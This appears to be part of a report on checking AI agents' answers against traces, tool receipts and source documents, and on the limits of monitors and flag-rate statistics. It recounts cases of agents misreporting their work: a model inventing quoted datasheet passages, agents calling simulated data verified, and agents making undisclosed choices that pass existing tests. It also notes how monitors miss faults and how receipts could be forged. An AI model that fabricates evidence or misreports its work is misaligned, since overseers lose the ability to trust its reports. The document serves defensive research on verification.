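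Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe a case from the chip maker Infineon, where agents extract figures from component datasheets. One model gave correct values without opening the datasheet and invented the passages it quoted as sources. A setting meant to put answers into a fixed format had accidentally blocked the model's tool calls. The answers passed the usual test, which compares the extracted value with the datasheet. A person found the problem by reading the trace.

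Ye and Lin then planted similar faults by making 50 runs in which the agent lacked either the tools for reading the datasheet or those for double-checking a value. They set every answer to a correct value, so comparing the answers with the datasheet flagged none of the runs. An answer-only check has even less information, because it lacks a reference for the right value.

Two rules that checked only which tools the agent had called flagged all 50 faulty runs and none of the 207 normal ones. But the researchers had removed exactly the tools the rules looked for, so the test guaranteed perfect recall. They say this result doesn't show how well the rules would find other failures.

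Judges can also give high scores to answers that the agent had no basis for. In a case study in *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), two frontier models gave a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1, although the agent had never retrieved the document that the answer depended on. Flynt's program, which compares the agent's searches with a list of the evidence it needed, gave the answer zero. This is a single example from the program's author, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

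A record of the right tool calls may not be enough to catch a wrong answer. In another test, Ye and Lin had the tools return either nothing or the datasheet for a different component. The models declined to answer in most of the 100 runs, but in 8 they gave a value, and all 8 values were wrong. The rules couldn't catch these runs because the agent had made all the expected calls. Six of the answers came from the wrong datasheet, and searching the correct one for the passages they quoted would have flagged all six, since none of the passages appear in it.

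## When to check the text and when to fetch more evidence

Judges usually do better with the trace or the environment state, but fetching both for every run takes a lot of resources and exposes private data to the checker. Many claims can be checked without either. A checker can first work out what evidence each claim needs, and a company with thousands of runs can use quick text checks to choose which ones to examine in full.

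### The least evidence for each kind of claim

The table gives the smallest amount of evidence that can settle each kind of claim, with the subscription answer as the example:

| Kind of claim | Least evidence | In the subscription answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure calculated from others in the answer | The text | The total is $62.46 | The listed prices add up to $60.46 |
| What the user asked for | The conversation | The user wanted a renewal date for each subscription | True, and one date is missing |
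| A public fact or rule | An outside source | Refunds take no more than five days | Depends on the provider's terms |
| A value the agent looked up | The tool result | The account page gave $15.49 for the video service | True |
| An action the agent took | The call log | The agent tried to cancel the duplicate | True |
| How things stand after the run | The environment state | The duplicate plan has ended | False, both plans are active |
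| Nothing is missing | The environment state, everywhere an item could be | These are all the subscriptions | False, a sixth is on another card |

Doing the checks in the right order can save work. The refund promise depends on the cancellation, so a checker who opens the provider's records first and finds both plans active does not need to look up the refund terms.

The error from the cancellation call is a good reason to doubt that the plan has ended, but only the provider's records can confirm whether it has.

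In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) sorts agents' claims in a similar way and includes interpretations, such as "Alice seems worried about the deadline". The checker confirms that emails from Alice exist, labels the statement as an inference and leaves the user to judge it. For a claim that a search found nothing, the checker confirms that the tool returned an empty result. That check wouldn't be enough for "these are all the subscriptions", because the agent never queried the second card.

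### Text checks as a first filter

Suppose a company's agent completes 10,000 runs, of which 500 are faulty. A text check with a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5% sorts them like this:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 9,025 | 9,325 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Staff who fully examine the 675 flagged runs will find a fault in about 30% of them, compared with 5% if they picked runs at random. But the filter misses 300 faulty runs, more than it catches.

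The company doesn't know that number, because it sees only which runs the check flagged. It can estimate it by fully examining a random 5% of the unflagged runs, or about 466. The expected number of faults in this sample is:

466 × 300/9,325 ≈ 15

If staff find 15 faults, the company estimates that the filter missed about 300 (15/466 × 9,325). It can then estimate the filter's recall as 200/(200 + 300), or 40%. In total, staff have examined 1,141 runs and found about 215 faults. The same number of runs picked at random would have contained about 57.

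The estimate is rough because the sample will usually contain between 8 and 22 faults by chance, which gives estimates from 160 to 440. Halving that range requires sampling about four times as many runs. The sample also has to be random, and the full examination has to include the trace and the environment state, because rereading the text would miss many of the faults that the first check missed. If the full examination misses a third of the faults, the estimate falls to about 200.

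Without such a sample, a low flag rate says little about how often the agent fails. The flag rate depends on three things:

flag rate = recall × failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − failure rate)

In the example, the flag rate is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 6.75%. Suppose an update to the agent doubles the number of faulty runs to 1,000 but makes their answers read like sound ones, so that recall drops to 5%. The check now flags 50 faulty runs and 450 sound ones, which lowers the flag rate to 5%. A manager who watches only the flag rate would think the agent had improved.

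A company that knows its filter's recall and false-alarm rate could solve the equation for the failure rate, but small errors can change the estimate a lot. With the original flag rate of 6.75%, using a false-alarm rate of 6% instead of 5% would lower the estimated failure rate from 5% to 2.2%.

Checking a random sample measures how often the agent fails but prevents few failures. When a mistake would be serious, fetching the evidence every time makes more sense. Basu suggests setting the policy by use, so that a trading bot blocks any answer that conflicts with the tool records, while a general assistant delivers it with a warning. One query to the provider may be enough to confirm that a subscription was cancelled.

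### Tracing every figure to a tool result

A short program can check many figures once it has the tool results. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a check that every monetary figure an agent states matches a tool result it received or a calculation from such results. Related checks recompute the stated total from the tool results and confirm that the agent made every tool call the task requires. These checks can all run without the correct answer being supplied in advance.

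These checks would catch the misread video price, because the tool results add up to $63.46 and the answer gives $60.46. Adding up the answer's own figures did not reveal the error.

Dubey tested the checks mainly on small models doing simulated tasks. On the runs Dubey had studied while writing the checks, recomputing the total caught 60% of the failures, and adding the check for required calls raised this to 96%. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, the figures were 54% and 93%. The checks raised no false alarms on the 63 sound runs in the original set or the 64 in the new set. A statistical monitor for unusual behaviour caught 54% of the failures in the original set but also flagged 11 of the 63 sound runs.

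There is less evidence for the rule about individual figures. Agents made up an input in only 2 of 175 ordinary runs. When Dubey provoked them into making up inputs, the rule caught 6 of 11 cases.

The rule also has to limit which calculations count. Subtracting the cost of cloud storage ($2.99) from the true price ($18.49) gives $15.50, one cent more than the misread price of $15.49. A program that allowed any subtraction and ignored differences of a cent would accept the misread price. With 20 figures there are more than a million possible sums, so many wrong totals would match one of them by chance.

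Even a strict rule accepts a wrong figure from the tool if the figure looks plausible. The check for required calls has a similar gap, because whoever lists the calls may forget one.

A failed check can also help the agent fix its answer. Dubey reran 55 failed runs from an earlier step. Trying again without feedback recovered 16%, and telling the agent which check had failed recovered 45%. Giving it the details, often including the correct total, did no better, at 36%.

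### Tracing a claim back through intermediate texts

Many claims aren't numerical, and many answers are rewritten several times. One agent may summarise documents, a second may combine the summaries, and a third may write the final answer. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a system that traces a claim back through these steps. The system needs the source documents, every intermediate text and a record of which texts were used to produce each one.

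VeriTrail splits the final answer into claims and gives an ID to every sentence in the texts used directly to produce that answer. A language model selects the sentences relevant to each claim. The program discards any ID that doesn't exist, so the model can't invent a quotation. The model then rates the claim as fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive.

If the claim has support, VeriTrail repeats the process on the texts used to produce the selected sentences. If not, it checks the texts used to produce every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something. It stops when it reaches the source documents or after a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row. If a summary supports a claim but the documents it summarizes don't, the summary probably introduced the error.

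An article on Microsoft's *VeriTrail* gives an example of each outcome. VeriTrail traced the claim that US lawmakers had tried to address the cost of diabetes supplies back through three intermediate texts to a quotation about a North Carolina bill to cap insulin prices. It rated the claim fully supported, though a strict reader might object that one state's insulin bill is narrower than the claim. In the other example, an answer attributed weak car sales in China partly to batteries that are hard to repair. The texts it was based on stated only that such problems "may" contribute to weak sales, or that they influence China's electric vehicle market. VeriTrail traced the error to the final answer.

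Metropolitansky and Larson tested the system with GPT-4o on 734 claims from summaries of novels and 560 claims from answers about news stories. The table compares it with a method that retrieves the 15 passages most similar to the claim, and with two models that received the sources directly. False alarms are supported claims that a method rejected:

| Method | Novels: unsupported claims found | Novels: false alarms | News: unsupported claims found | News: false alarms |
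|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one negative verdict | 86.5% | 17.2% | 89.8% | 23.8% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three in a row | 70.8% | 3.6% | 55.9% | 3.3% |
| Retrieval of similar passages | 69.8% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, all the sources | 31.2% | 9.7% | 70.1% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, as much as fitted | 17.7% | 1.3% | 29.1% | 6.2% |

With the stricter stopping rule, VeriTrail found about as many unsupported claims as retrieval did, with far fewer false alarms. The models that read the sources directly are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

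For the subscription agent, the method could show whether a wrong price first appeared in a helper agent's summary of the account page or in the main agent's answer. It couldn't confirm the cancellation, because it takes the source text as true and doesn't include a check of the account. A company that stores only the documents and the final answer can't use the method to find which step introduced an error.

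### Looking for decisions the answer doesn't mention

The methods so far start from something the agent wrote, but an agent can also fail to mention a choice that the user would want to know about. For example, it might drop incomplete records from a dataset before calculating an average. Every figure in its answer could match a tool result, even though the average now describes a different group of people.

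*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that search for such choices in software projects. In one experiment, a monitor received the requirements and a program with five planted changes, such as scoring answers by similar meaning instead of an exact match. All the changes passed the project's existing tests. Another experiment used 100 real coding sessions, each cut off before the user objected to a decision the agent had made. The monitor had to identify that decision and point to the evidence for it.

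Sun and colleagues wrote a program that organises the record before the monitor reads it, to make the evidence easier to find. In a coding session, the program groups each request with the agent's actions and response, links related groups and keeps a reference to the original passage. It uses fixed rules, not a language model.

When eight models read the original record, they cited at least one relevant passage in 34% to 55% of the coding sessions, depending on the model. Every model improved with the organised version, and the range rose to 37% to 61%. This measure is lenient because one relevant passage is enough, even if the model also cites irrelevant ones.

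Long records made the task harder. For three of the models, the average share fell from 67% in the shortest third of the sessions to 42% in the longest third. Organising the record raised the share in the longest third by about 11 percentage points. A company that sends monitors the complete trace therefore can't assume they will find the important part.

Sun and colleagues also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five case studies. In one, a program's connection test had passed because it reused a stored response. With the monitor, Codex told the user that nobody had verified the live connection. Five selected cases don't show how often the monitor would help users or bother them with decisions they don't care about.

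### Pointers to evidence

Searching the record is easier if the agent says where to look. For example, the subscription assistant could attach a lookup ID to each price and the cancellation call's ID to the claim "I have cancelled the duplicate music plan".

An answer-only checker can read these IDs only as text. The agent can invent an ID or cite a real call that doesn't support the claim. An ID helps only if the checker opens the record and compares it with the claim, and only if the agent didn't write that record. If the agent keeps its own log and writes "cancellation confirmed" there, citing that entry only repeats the claim.

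In Basu's system, the software that runs the agent also runs its tools and writes a receipt for every call. The receipt holds an ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some extracted facts and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code that almost certainly changes if the data does. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that it keeps from the model. If the agent writes "Alice sent you five emails" and gives an ID, the checker finds the receipt, verifies the signature and checks whether the receipt records five results. If no receipt has that ID, the agent made up the call.

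Basu tested this on 1,200 answers with planted errors and 600 without. The system detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that a search found nothing, and 87.6% of wrong counts. Its lowest detection rate was 78.4%, for sources that the agent had never opened. It also flagged 4% of the answers without planted errors. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, which doesn't match the 87% average across its six error types, each with 200 cases.

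In the receipt format printed in the paper, the signature covers the hashes but not the number of results or the extracted facts, which the checker compares with the answer. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could change those fields without invalidating the signature. A careful developer would sign them too, or recompute them from the original output.

Basu's receipts protect against an agent that makes things up, but the company running the agent holds the signing key and could forge them. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent records and found that they rarely reported protecting traces against tampering. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request sign the receipt instead. The music provider would sign a record of the cancellation request, and neither the agent nor the company running it could forge the signature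 without stealing the provider's key. If someone did steal the key, users could not trust receipts from the time of the theft until the provider revoked it.

A pointer to a live web page can also go stale, because the page may change before anyone checks it. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) avoids this by storing fixed copies of sources and giving permanent IDs to documents and passages.

Pointers show what the agent cited but not what it left out. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) adds a fixed set of records that the checker can use to find omissions. If the set contained six subscription records and the answer cited five, the checker would detect the missing one. The checker also abstains when the evidence for a claim is missing. However, the set of records may itself be incomplete.

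Even a genuine record of the right lookup doesn't prove that the agent understood the result. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) requires every claim to be traceable to specific evidence, but also lists ways an agent can fail after retrieving it, such as never receiving the relevant passage or misinterpreting it.

### Evidence that nobody uses

More evidence doesn't guarantee a better verdict. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. In most of those 60 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that they were "simulated" and still reported the gyms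 as verified.

Noticing a problem often didn't help either. Something flagged an error in 29 runs, and the system responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or changing its plan. None of these responses fully removed the mistaken belief or faulty data behind the problem.

These figures probably overstate how often agents ignore evidence, because the study included only failed runs and so left out any in which the agent noticed a contradiction, fixed its mistake and succeeded. A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers had no measure of how well its labels matched human ones. It labeled 74% of the runs as ones where an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught the error, but nobody reran them with such a checker.

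A text search of the raw logs, done independently of the annotator, found that a content filter had stopped the agent in charge in 25 of 58 runs by one system. The surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A checker with only that answer would have blamed the agents' reasoning.

Agents may also fail to open the best evidence. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions that required a chemistry simulator. When the simulator's report arrived as a file, three GPT models skipped it in 42% to 60% of runs. Usually they instead read a second output file they had set up themselves, which gave the same values with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the second file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the extra digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750.

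A pointer to the second file would have led to a real simulation result, and a careless checker might have accepted the answer because the digits looked the same. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the way the agent received the report caused such errors by continuing identical GPT-5.2 runs from the same completed simulation. Accuracy was 71.2% when the report appeared directly in the conversation and 61.8% when the agent had to open it.

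A checker may also find the right evidence and misunderstand it. When Sun and colleagues organised the record of planted code changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed lines rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining what had changed stayed at 0.60.

In the chemistry test, a specific instruction helped more than a general one. Telling the GPT models to round correctly didn't stop them from skipping the report or improve their use of the values they saw. When told to answer from the report, they almost never skipped it, and when they saw the right value, they chose the right answer about 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tested agents, not checkers, but a company could similarly try telling a judge which record to compare with each claim.
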